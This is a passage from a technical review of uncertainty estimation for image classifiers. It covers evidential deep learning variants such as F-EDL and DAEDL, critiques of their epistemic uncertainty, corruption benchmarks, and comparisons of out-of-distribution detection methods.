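average of ‖y − π‖² over the flexible Dirichlet + ‖y − p‖²

Here y is the label, coded as in EDL's loss, and π is a set of class probabilities drawn from the distribution. The second part pushes the weights p toward the correct class. It replaces EDL's penalty on misleading evidence and needs no adjustable weight.

The first part of the loss equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the summed variances, and that sum is F-EDL's epistemic uncertainty. Training therefore pushes down epistemic uncertainty on every training example, whether clear or ambiguous. For any given average prediction, the loss is lowest when the variance is zero, so a distribution with two peaks doesn't reduce it. As in EDL, no term directly raises uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs.

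The choice of penalty had little effect on F-EDL, except when the penalty was based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, like EDL's. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, F-EDL had an AUPR of 91.2% with its own penalty and 89.3% with none. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, its accuracy averaged 35% and varied greatly between runs, so training must often have failed.

Yoon and Kim prove that the flexible Dirichlet becomes an ordinary one when τ = 1 and p = α/α₀. They also state that the number of peaks equals the number of nonzero weights in p. This is not true in general, because several nonzero weights allow several peaks but do not guarantee them. For example, when α = (2, 2, 2), τ = 1 and the three weights are equal, the distribution is, by their first result, an ordinary Dirichlet with a single peak at the center.

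Yoon and Kim left DAEDL's density estimate out of F-EDL because good estimates are hard to obtain for complex data. Leaving it out also made predictions faster. In their CIFAR-10 timing test, F-EDL took 1.28 seconds per batch of 64 images, compared with 2.68 for DAEDL and 1.26 for EDL. But without the density estimate, F-EDL lost DAEDL's guarantee that an input with sufficiently unusual features gets a flat distribution, and none of the theorems about F-EDL concerns distance from the training data.

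### Where F-EDL improves detection

Even without density, F-EDL detected house numbers much better than DAEDL did. The table shows AUPR for four tests, with ID inputs as the positive class. In the two imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, the rarest class has one tenth or one hundredth as many training images as the most common.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | Mildly imbalanced CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | Heavily imbalanced CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | Dirty-MNIST vs. clothing |
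|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | not reported | not reported | not reported | 98.1% |
| EDL | 79.1% | 72.2% | 52.0% | 92.2% |
| I-EDL | 83.0% | 79.8% | 52.9% | 94.1% |
| R-EDL | 85.0% | 60.6% | 48.7% | 90.9% |
| DAEDL | 85.5% | 69.4% | 51.0% | 99.4% |
| F-EDL | 91.2% | 85.4% | 62.6% | 99.8% |

On ordinary CIFAR-10, the large gain is limited to SVHN. Against CIFAR-100, F-EDL's AUPR was 88.4% and DAEDL's was 88.2%, and the two models' accuracies were also almost equal. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) has since reported a large gain on the same SVHN test, where its method beat R-EDL by 8.9% with uncertainty mass as the score.

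Yoon and Kim also scored the models differently. They scored the older evidential methods as the original papers had, mainly by precision, but scored F-EDL by variance. For an ordinary Dirichlet, the variance score is the total uncertainty divided by the precision plus one, so it combines ambiguity with the amount of evidence. Some of F-EDL's advantage may come from this score, and applying it to DAEDL would help show whether it does.

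DAEDL loses its lead over plain EDL in AUPR when the classes are imbalanced. Against SVHN, its AUPR is slightly lower than EDL's at both levels of imbalance, although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The gap is clearer against CIFAR-100 under mild imbalance, where DAEDL scores 74.6% and EDL scores 80.1%. Density estimation is a likely cause, because the rarest class under heavy imbalance has about 50 images, far too few to estimate how hundreds of features vary together. In AUROC, however, DAEDL outperforms EDL against SVHN under heavy imbalance, with 64% compared with 58%.

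### Ambiguous digits and a simple baseline

On Dirty-MNIST, the plain MSP detects clothing better than EDL, I-EDL and R-EDL. The AUPR figures understate the gap because the test set has 70,000 digits and only 10,000 pictures of clothing, so even a random detector would have an AUPR of 87.5%. By AUROC, R-EDL reached 59%, EDL 62% and I-EDL 69%, while the MSP reached 89%, DAEDL 96% and F-EDL 98%.

Three methods designed to report evidence therefore did much worse than a softmax probability on the kind of data where they should have done better. EDL also classified these digits less accurately than the softmax network (77% compared with 84%), so poor learning may explain part of its failure. The MSP did better than Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment with softmax entropy would suggest.

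The success of DAEDL and F-EDL suggests that evidential networks can work well despite ambiguity. But an ablation shows that the flexible Dirichlet accounts for only about a quarter of F-EDL's gain in AUPR over EDL. When Yoon and Kim fixed τ at 1 and p at α/α₀, which reduces the distribution to an ordinary Dirichlet, the AUPR was still 97.9%, 5.7 points above EDL. Learning p and τ added another 1.9 points. The restricted version keeps F-EDL's exponentials, spectral normalization and other training choices, which probably explain most of the gain.

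The pattern is similar when CIFAR-100 is the training set and SVHN supplies the OOD images. EDL had an AUPR of 56.2%, the restricted version 71.7% and full F-EDL 75.4%. EDL's accuracy in this test was only 46%, although Qu and colleagues measured 71% on the same dataset. Such a large difference between implementations makes EDL an unreliable baseline on CIFAR-100. DAEDL was the worst method in this comparison at separating correct predictions from errors, with an AUPR of 86%, compared with 91% for EDL and 94% for F-EDL.

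Yoon and Kim report that F-EDL's epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, but acknowledge that the method doesn't fully separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. F-EDL also works only for classification and still relies on an added penalty to control epistemic uncertainty. They suggest looking for a training objective that is stable without the penalty.

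## Do evidential outputs measure lack of knowledge?

Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data could remove, so a measure of it should shrink as the training set grows. This can be tested without OOD inputs by training the same network on larger and larger samples from one distribution and checking whether its estimate of epistemic uncertainty on new ID inputs falls toward zero. Evidential networks often detect OOD inputs well, but nothing in the loss used in evidential deep learning (EDL) makes this estimate fall as the training set grows.

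### Why the loss ignores the number of examples

The first part of EDL's loss is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the Dirichlet. For a fixed average, raising the precision always lowers the variance, so this part of the loss is lowest when the variance is zero, no matter how few examples the network has seen.

EDL's penalty, with weight λ, has the opposite effect because it favors a flat Dirichlet. Suppose the network can't distinguish between the training images in a group, where 70% are labeled "cat" and 30% "dog". The table compares two Dirichlets with the correct average, (0.7, 0.3). For simplicity, the penalty here is λ times the divergence of the whole Dirichlet from a flat one.

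| Parameters | Squared error of the average | Variance | Divergence from flat | Loss, λ = 0 | Loss, λ = 0.01 | Loss, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 0.42 | 0.038 | 0.60 | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.518 |
| (700, 300) | 0.42 | 0.0004 | 2.82 | 0.420 | 0.449 | 0.702 |

At λ = 0.01 the loss is lower at a precision of 1,000 than at 10, and at λ = 0.1 it is lower at 10. The number of images doesn't affect the losses, so seven cats in ten images give the same values as seven million in ten million.

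Bayesian inference avoids this because the prior counts once, while every label adds information. EDL applies its penalty to every example, so the penalty grows as fast as the data. Starting from a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives (8, 4) after ten images and (701, 301) after 1,000. If a logarithmic loss replaces the squared error, EDL with λ = 0.01 gives (71, 31) in both cases.

Carlotti and colleagues show that this logarithmic version of EDL is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in an unusual model, where each training example has its own class probabilities that must be inferred from a single label. A thousand similar images are therefore treated as a thousand separate inference problems. For a network that fits its training labels perfectly, they derive an uncertainty mass of K/(K + 1/λ) on every training example. They checked this on 100,000 points from two well-separated clusters.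 The formula's value and the trained network's average were both 0.167 with λ = 0.1, and both 0.004 with λ = 0.002.

The penalty that Sensoy and colleagues originally proposed leaves out evidence for the correct class. If an image's label is never in doubt, nothing in their loss limits the evidence for that label, so the optimal amount is infinite. The amount a real network outputs for such an image must therefore depend on things like the network's architecture and training time.

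### Why labels cannot teach an honest spread

A Dirichlet output is a second-order prediction, meaning a distribution over class probabilities. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that a network cannot learn from labels how wide this distribution should be. In their simplest example, a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses. A loss without a penalty is then lowest for a Dirichlet with mean 0.7 and no spread, which represents certainty that the probability of heads is exactly 0.7.

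Estimating the spread by ordinary statistics would require a sample of probabilities, such as 0.66, 0.71 and 0.74. No such sample can exist, because the coin has only one probability of heads. The tosses contain no correct value for the spread, which describes what the learner knows about the coin.

Shen et al. found that the proofs of two of the paper's theorems took the differential entropy of a distribution with no spread to be 0, when it is −∞. They show that the spread does not vanish for any positive penalty weight λ, so the theorem about small penalties is false and the one about large penalties holds in a stronger form. The theorem about losses without a penalty still holds.

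A second paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), examines whether some other loss could do better. For ordinary probabilities, a loss is a proper scoring rule if reporting one's true belief minimizes expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Squared error is strictly proper, so someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance does best by reporting 70%.

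The second-order version starts from a learner's belief Q about the class probabilities. To find the expected loss of a report, one draws class probabilities from Q, draws a label from those, and applies the loss to the report and the label. The paper's theorem for classification states that the resulting rule cannot be proper if the loss meets either of two conditions:

- The loss is almost continuous in the report, and one report gets a lower loss than another on a label exactly when it gives that label a higher average probability.
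- For some label, a report that gives it a lower average probability than another report does nevertheless gets a lower loss on it. The other labels must also not cancel this advantage: the total by which the report's losses on them exceed its loss on this label must be no larger than the same total for the other report.

The second condition is meant for losses that penalize certainty heavily. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions don't cover every loss, and conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable loss function.

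The first case is too broad, at least in the January 2023 version. With two classes, a loss that takes the squared error of the report's average and ignores the report's spread meets the first condition. That loss is still proper, because no report has a lower expected loss than an honest one. But it isn't strictly proper, since every report with the right average has the same expected loss.

The conclusion that matters for EDL still holds, because the probability of each label depends only on the average of Q. Dir(7, 3) and Dir(700, 300) have the same average, so a learner who believes one and a learner who believes the other expect the same loss from any given report. The same reports are therefore best for both learners, and no loss on labels can make honesty the single best choice for both of them. Bengs and colleagues infer that second-order learning has to be Bayesian and needs a prior,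 which then influences how much uncertainty the learner reports.

### A target that doesn't move with the data

Shen et al. worked out what several evidential methods would output with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. For Posterior Networks, Natural Posterior Networks and a later version of Prior Networks, the ideal Dirichlet parameters for input x are

αₖ = 1 + p(k|x) / λ

where p(k|x) is the true probability of class k. The methods' different motivations lead to the same target. For EDL's squared error the target is also fixed but has no simple formula, and the proof uses a penalty on the whole Dirichlet, not the original one. I-EDL falls outside the theorem.

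The target's precision is K + 1/λ. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the default in the experiments, it equals 10,010 for every ID input, whether clear or ambiguous, common or rare. The aleatoric estimate also depends on λ. For example, true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.88 bits. The target gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.79 bits at λ = 1 and 0.88 bits at λ = 0.01.

Shen et al. then ran the training-size test on image classifiers. As the training sets grew, accuracy on held-out images rose, but the average mutual information hardly changed and never approached zero.

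Jürgens and colleagues (2024), as Shen et al. describe, propose judging such outputs against the spread of predictions for one input when an ordinary model is fitted to each of many training sets of the same size. This spread shows how much the prediction depends on which data the learner happened to get. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.046 with 100 tosses and 0.0046 with 10,000. EDL with a logarithmic loss and λ = 0.01 gives about 0.045 in both cases, which is nearly right for 100 tosses but ten times too wide for 10,000.

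For a coin, setting λ to one over the number of tosses would fix this. A classifier would need a different λ for every input, because some kinds of image are much more common in the training set than others. Yoon and Kim summarize the finding of Jürgens and colleagues as a fixed budget of uncertainty, which makes EDL's estimates relative. The estimates may show that one input is more uncertain than another, but not how uncertain either is.

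### Evidence as an energy score

If the amount of evidence is arbitrary, something else must explain why it works for OOD detection. Shen et al. point to a connection with energy scores. The log precision acts as the negative energy, so training a Prior Network on outliers is nearly the same as Liu et al.'s energy training. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the target log precision is about 9.2 for ID inputs and 2.3 for OOD inputs.

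This explanation fits best when a method trains on OOD examples. Without them, the network has a training target only for ID inputs, and its evidence for unfamiliar inputs depends on how it extrapolates.

Two experiments support the comparison. Shen et al. varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values always gave a better average AUROC over four OOD datasets. A smaller λ raises the evidence target without giving the network more data. They also replaced the usual objective with the squared difference between the logarithms of the parameters and those of their targets, and concluded from maps of uncertainty on two-dimensional data that the choice of objective made no real difference. Density estimates and OOD training examples mattered more, and a method with neither could not distinguish the region of the training data from the rest of the plane.

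Shen et al. propose reintroducing uncertainty about the model. They train 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data, and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This avoids the limits on learning from labels because the network has a distribution to copy. They report that its epistemic uncertainty falls as the training data grow, as it should, and that the method was among the best at detecting both OOD inputs and errors. Prediction takes a single forward pass, but training requires 100 extra networks.

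The scale of the uncertainty is still partly a matter of choice. Random 80% subsets overlap heavily, so the standard deviation of a simple average across them is only half what it would be across fresh datasets. The teachers may also share an error or agree on an OOD input, and the copy inherits these weaknesses.

### F-EDL on growing training sets

To answer the criticism, Yoon and Kim trained EDL, DAEDL and F-EDL on seven subsets of CIFAR-10, from 500 images to the full 50,000, and averaged each model's epistemic uncertainty over a fixed test set. F-EDL's average uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, while EDL's and DAEDL's showed no consistent trend.

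This is the right behavior, but F-EDL's loss doesn't explain it, because the loss favors zero variance even with 500 images. Yoon and Kim say that spectral normalization limits the evidence by limiting the size of the network's outputs, and they concede that F-EDL still relies on external regularization.

A simpler cause may be that the network becomes more confident as it learns to classify better. F-EDL's epistemic score is a variance, which shrinks as the average moves toward one class. For an ordinary two-class Dirichlet with precision 10, the variance is 0.044 when the average is (0.6, 0.4) and 0.009 when it is (0.95, 0.05), a drop of four fifths with the same amount of evidence. A softmax classifier's confidence would probably rise with more data too, but that would not prove that it measures epistemic uncertainty.

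Ambiguous images would make a better test. For a digit halfway between a 7 and a 9, more data should narrow the spread without moving the average away from an even split. A steady fall in the spread on such images would be much stronger evidence for F-EDL. Dirty-MNIST already contains suitable digits.

### Does evidence from density escape the problem?

The proofs apply to evidence that a network learns by minimizing a loss on labels. A density estimate can come from the inputs alone, so it might provide the missing information about how much data lies nearby, depending on how a method uses it.

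Posterior Networks learn their density and features together through the evidential loss, so they have the same fixed target as the other methods. Their certainty budget limits the total evidence, but the network can still raise the density at the training examples by packing their features closer together. DAEDL fits its density outside the loss but uses it only to shrink the logits that the loss produced. This helps identify where evidence should be low, but it doesn't determine how much evidence there should be.

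The density-informed pseudo-counts of Carlotti and colleagues go further. They train an ordinary classifier, fit a density estimate separately, and set

αₖ = 1 + n · d(x) · p̂ₖ(x)

where n is the number of training examples, d(x) is the estimated density and p̂ₖ(x) is the classifier's probability for class k. No second-order loss is involved, so the theorems of Bengs and colleagues and of Shen et al. don't apply. Carlotti and colleagues prove that if both estimates converge to the truth, the Dirichlet closes in on the true class probabilities as n grows. The method therefore passes the training-size test by design, at least in theory. They did not retrain it on growing training sets.

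Their CIFAR-10 experiment departs from the theory by standardizing the log densities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training set, because raw densities of high-dimensional data can be too small for a computer to handle. An image with an average log density then gets d(x) = 1. With 40,000 training examples, it gets 40,000 units of evidence, however few of those examples resemble it. The evidence still grows with n, but its scale comes from the standardization.

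The evidence for unfamiliar inputs also grows with the number of training examples, because the density comes from normal distributions, which are positive everywhere. An image whose log density is ten standard deviations below average gets 1.8 units of evidence with 40,000 training examples. With 40 million examples and the same density, it would get about 1,800, even if none of the new examples resembled it.

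The method therefore addresses the complaint that evidence doesn't reflect the amount of data, but someone still has to decide which examples are close enough to a given input to count as evidence about it. Bengs and colleagues' point about priors also applies to this decision, which depends on the choice of features, density model and scale.

### Ranking inputs and measuring ignorance

Carlotti and colleagues also removed parts of their formula one at a time, training on CIFAR-10. The Brier score is for in-distribution images, and lower is better.

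| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 0.10 | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| Without n | 95.0% | 0.77 | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| Without the density | 95.0% | 0.08 | 50.4% | 50.1% |
| Without the classifier's probabilities | 10.0% | 0.90 | 90.0% | 96.9% |

Removing n reduces the evidence for a typical image from 40,000 units to one, and its top class probability from nearly 1 to at most 0.18. Detection stays the same because every input keeps its place in the ranking. In a separate test, multiplying the density by anything from 0.1 to 10 also left the AUROC unchanged. These detection results therefore cannot show whether the amount of evidence is correct, even to within a factor of 40,000.

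The last row shows a more extreme case, in which the model lacks the classifier's probabilities and guesses the class at random. It still detects OOD images as well as before because the density uses the trained classifier's features. Its score reflects how unusual an image is and carries no information about which label is right.

Shen et al. accept that evidential methods can be efficient OOD detectors and object only to treating their outputs as measures of how much a network knows. A correct ranking of scans is enough for a hospital that wants a doctor to check the strangest 5%. To judge whether labeling another thousand scans would make the diagnoses more reliable, the hospital needs an estimate whose size depends on what the network has learned from existing scans.

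## How do the methods compare on common tests and under gradual shift?

Most of the detection tests so far pair a training set with an entirely different collection of images. Once a model is in use, its data often change more gradually. A camera lens may collect a little more dust each week while the objects in front of it stay the same. A useful uncertainty estimate should rise as the pictures get worse and the classifier makes more mistakes.

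### Corrupted images at five levels of severity

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test sets for this kind of covariate shift. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10 with 19 types, which gives 95 versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test sets are meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that weren't in its training data.

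*SwordBench* (2026), a study of methods for steering image models, leaves out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object. The label is still valid in principle, but such an image is ambiguous as well as unfamiliar, so some of the extra uncertainty should be aleatoric.

CIFAR-10-C is also limited by its small images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a forerunner of Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper, reports that robustness on 32 × 32 images does not predict robustness on larger ones. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) adds that neither set fully covers real-world variation.

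### Calibration gets worse as the shift grows

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet using 80 image distortions, 16 types at five severity levels. Accuracy fell and calibration worsened as severity increased. The methods had similarly small calibration errors at low severity, but ensembles of ten networks had the smallest at high severity. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the filters in a single network didn't help at medium or high severity, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't come from size alone.

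Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images, but its calibration error rose considerably as corruption became more severe. It still did better than no scaling. The rise is unsurprising, since the developer chooses one temperature on clean data and keeps it. Suppose a network is 90% confident and 90% accurate on clean images, but 70% confident and 50% accurate on badly corrupted ones. Its confidence has fallen by 20 percentage points less than its accuracy. Calibration can therefore worsen with severity while the lower confidence makes corrupted images easier to detect.

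The methods ranked differently on MNIST. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier score when Ovadia and colleagues rotated or shifted the digits by large amounts. Most of the other methods were highly confident about notMNIST's typeface characters.

### Detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images

Yoon and Kim treated corruption as a detection problem, with clean CIFAR-10 images as ID and CIFAR-10-C images as OOD. They repeated the test in 2025, adding F-EDL and R-EDL. The table gives AUPR in percent, averaged over the 19 types of corruption, with ID as the positive class. Each corrupted set is as large as the clean one, so a random detector would score 50%.

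| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| EDL | 54.8 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| I-EDL | 56.3 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| R-EDL | 57.4 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 69.3 | 73.6 |
| DAEDL | 57.9 | 63.2 | 67.5 | 72.2 | 77.7 |
| F-EDL | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 78.7 |

The severity of the shift affects scores much more than the choice of method does. The MSP's score rises by 18.6 points from severity 1 to severity 5, while replacing the MSP with F-EDL adds 2.6 points at severity 1 and 3.7 at severity 5. EDL scores lower than the MSP at every severity level, but on corrupted MNIST digits it scored 82.8% to the MSP's 78.5%, and DAEDL reached 92.4%.

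All of these figures use an aleatoric score. Yoon and Kim argue that this score suits the test because corruption is a change in the data, and DAEDL's lead was larger with it than with precision. But light fog that leaves a dog easy to recognize adds little ambiguity. If a classifier becomes less certain about such a picture, training it on more pictures of dogs in fog could reduce the added uncertainty, which makes that uncertainty epistemic.

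### Why small shifts are hard to detect

A mildly corrupted image is close to its original, so the scores of clean and corrupted images overlap. Suppose the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If corruption raises every score by 1, the AUROC is 76%. If it raises every score by 0.2, the AUROC is 56%, because scores differ much more between images than between an image and its corrupted version.

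A small shift is easier to detect from many images than from one. Averaging the scores of 100 independent images reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. If all 100 have the same corruption, the shift of 0.2 is two standard deviations, and the AUROC for telling a corrupted batch from a clean one is 92%. A developer could use such averages to watch for a dirty lens, but not to identify a single strange photograph among ordinary ones.

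Failing to detect a mild shift may also do little harm if the classifier still labels the images correctly, and under the narrower definition those images aren't OOD.

If a model keeps learning while it is in use, a gradual shift may barely raise its epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues ran a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on a simulated stream of loan applications and updated it after each one. They changed the applicants from older people with high salaries to younger people with low salaries but kept the approval rule the same. Epistemic uncertainty rose slightly and briefly when the change was abrupt, but was largely unaffected when it was gradual, presumably because the forest had time to learn about the new applicants as they arrived.

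### Shared benchmarks and contaminated test sets

Comparisons are easier to trust when researchers can't choose favorable test data, so shared benchmarks such as OpenOOD specify in advance which image collections count as near-OOD and far-OOD for each training set. Researchers can then test their detectors on the same images and report the same metrics.

The results still depend on whether the OOD images are actually OOD. A photograph from another collection can easily contain an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a dog in a picture labeled "garden". If 20% of the images labeled OOD actually show ImageNet classes, a detector that ranks every image correctly gets an AUROC of only 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. A detector that responds to photographic style instead of objects could score higher.

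Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built the NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") test set to address this problem. According to Hofman and colleagues, it contains 5,879 images in 64 categories, each checked by hand to make sure it shows nothing from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its makers also released 2,715 cleaned images from eleven older OOD test sets, along with 17 sets of artificial images for finding specific weaknesses.

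Checking images by hand removes wrong labels but doesn't determine which images are "near". In the OpenOOD tests for ImageNet, NINCO and SSB-hard both count as near-OOD. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's. A deep ensemble tested by Hofman and colleagues had an AUROC of 84.9% on NINCO but 71.7% on SSB-hard. Its AUROC was also lower on both far-OOD sets than on NINCO, at 82.5% on textures and 81.5% on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. OpenOOD's near and far labels for ImageNet reflect the results of earlier detectors, so they may not match how hard the datasets are for other detectors.

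### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in November 2026, alongside their software library probly. They tested more than 20 methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet-18. They ran each method three times, used equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and scored each method by the measure of epistemic uncertainty from its original paper.

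Several of the methods are credal, meaning they represent a prediction by a set of possible class probabilities. If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the credal set contains every probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Its epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, which is 0.97 − 0.47 = 0.50 bits. The mutual information for the same two predictions is only 0.09 bits.

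The table shows AUROC in percent for some of the methods. The credal wrapper builds its credal sets from an ordinary ensemble. CreRL, short for credal relative likelihood, trains networks that start with strong biases toward different classes.

| Method | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
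| Temperature scaling | 78.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| EDL | 73.5 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior Network | 54.7 | 56.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Natural Posterior Network | not reported | not reported | 25.6 | 22.0 |
| SNGP | 75.2 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 88.4 |
| DDU | 68.1 | 79.8 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.5 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
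| CreRL | 80.6 | 82.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |

Hofman and colleagues do not specify the plain network's score. It is probably the entropy of the softmax output, since their library includes entropy but not yet the MSP or energy as detection scores. The plain network beats EDL, Posterior Networks and SNGP in all four columns, even though that score has no epistemic component. However, its 2.2-point lead over EDL on the far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 is no larger than EDL's standard deviation over the three runs.

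The deep ensemble, the credal wrapper and CreRL beat the plain network on both datasets. This agrees with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles stayed best calibrated under severe corruption. Ensembles have therefore shown an advantage under two kinds of shift, in studies seven years apart.

The Natural Posterior Network's AUROC of 22% on far-OOD images is far below chance, so the network usually scores OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. Reversing its ranking would give 78%. The cause could be a failure of the density estimate, as with Glow on house numbers, or a wrong sign in the code. There is no ImageNet result to check the figure against, so it is weak evidence about the method.

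### Rankings that change with the dataset

DDU's rank changes most clearly, falling from fifth of 27 entries on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images to the bottom five of 24 on ImageNet's. This may be partly because DDU needs a separate covariance matrix for each class. CIFAR-10 provides about 4,500 training images per class for the 512 features of a ResNet-18, whereas ImageNet provides about 1,300 per class for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. With fewer images than features, the data alone cannot determine a class's covariance. DAEDL uses the same kind of density estimate and might have the same problem, but Hofman and colleagues tested neither DAEDL nor F-EDL.

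The Posterior Network detects out-of-distribution inputs moderately well on CIFAR-10 but performs at nearly chance level on ImageNet. It had to fit 1,000 class densities into 16 features for ImageNet, compared with ten densities in six features for CIFAR-10.

The networks were also trained differently on the two datasets. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights and trained for 200 passes over the data, while the ImageNet networks started from already trained weights and trained for 20 more passes. The members of the ImageNet ensemble therefore all started from the same weights and could differ only through randomness in the later training. This may be why the ensemble improved on the plain network by just 0.6 points on near-OOD images for ImageNet, compared with 2.9 points for CIFAR-10.

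Label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be slightly less than fully certain about each label, made almost no difference to detection on ImageNet but lowered the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 87.2% to 76.7%.

### The same networks with a different score

In these tests, the credal wrapper and the deep ensemble use the same ten trained networks, so the wrapper's gains of 0.8 to 2.4 points over the ensemble come entirely from how it turns the networks' predictions into a score. CreRL trains its own networks and does about as well as the wrapper, so the choice of score may also account for much of CreRL's lead over the ensemble.

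The choice of uncertainty score can make a good method look barely better than chance. Hofman and colleagues repeated the tests with a measure based on whether the networks choose different classes. Two networks that give "cat" 0.9 and 0.6 both choose "cat", so by this measure they don't disagree. With the same networks and CIFAR-100 images, the deep ensemble's AUROC fell from 90.1% to 79.9%, and SNGP's fell from 84.7% to 56.3%.

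Reducing the computation an ensemble needs can also remove the disagreement among its members. The benchmark includes an ensemble that saves computation by having its ten members share all their layers except the last. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was about 50% for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, so varying only the last layer in this way produced no useful disagreement.

### Architecture and tuning

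Yoon and Kim's results and those of Hofman and colleagues overlap in one test, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Yoon and Kim list an AUROC of 80.6% for EDL and 86.0% for DAEDL, both with the older VGG-16 architecture. Hofman and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and got 86.1% for EDL and 87.2% for the plain network. Changing the architecture and training setup improved EDL about as much as replacing it with DAEDL did. The plain network's score is even higher than DAEDL's, but nobody has tested the two under the same conditions.

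Tuning can also favor a new method. Yoon and Kim searched for the learning rate and penalty weight that worked best for DAEDL but did not retune most of the older methods. Hofman and colleagues generally used the settings recommended in each method's original paper. This avoids favoring one method, but settings chosen for small images may work badly on ImageNet. Their results apply to the versions they tested, and more tuning might improve some of the methods.

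### Other uses of the same uncertainty estimates

The ranking of methods changes again when the task is to catch mistakes on ID images. In selective prediction, a classifier declines to answer on the images it is most uncertain about, and its score is its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over different rates of refusal. On ImageNet, the plain network scored 92.7%, the deep ensemble 93.5%, EDL 90.7% and the Posterior Network 87.9%. The Laplace approximation, one of the better detectors of far-OOD images, scored 91.6%, below the plain network.

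Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which the method chooses which examples people label next. They started with 1,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Average accuracy was 79.4% for a plain network with randomly chosen images, 84.3% for a deep ensemble that chose by epistemic uncertainty, and 62.2% for EDL. Part of the ensemble's gain came from better predictions, since ensembles did well even with randomly chosen images. On one artificial tabular dataset, the ensemble reached 78.3% when choosing by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when choosing by total uncertainty, both below the 87.5% of a plain network with randomly chosen examples.

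Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for developers who need one method for all these tasks, and suggest DDU for those who can train only one network. On ImageNet, however, temperature scaling detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than DDU did, and it requires only one extra parameter.

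## Is being out of distribution the same as lacking knowledge?

In the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, some methods that detected OOD inputs well were poor at catching the model's mistakes, which suggests that the two tasks depend on different properties of an input. Li and colleagues go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They argue that uncertainty and OOD detection are fundamentally different, so improving a classifier's uncertainty estimates cannot make it a reliable OOD detector.

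### The argument step by step

1. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the labels it knows is right.
2. OOD detection concerns whether the input came from the training distribution.
3. An input from the training distribution can have an uncertain label, and an input from elsewhere can get a confident one.
4. Therefore even a perfect estimate of label uncertainty would misjudge where some inputs came from.

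Li and colleagues similarly argue against using distances in feature space, which feature collapse can make useless. The logits depend on the same features, so they can fail on the same inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, and its confidence on pictures of dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on pictures of trucks.

The fourth step follows if the other three are true. Those three may hold for every kind of uncertainty or only for the scores that researchers commonly use.

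### Familiar images with several valid labels

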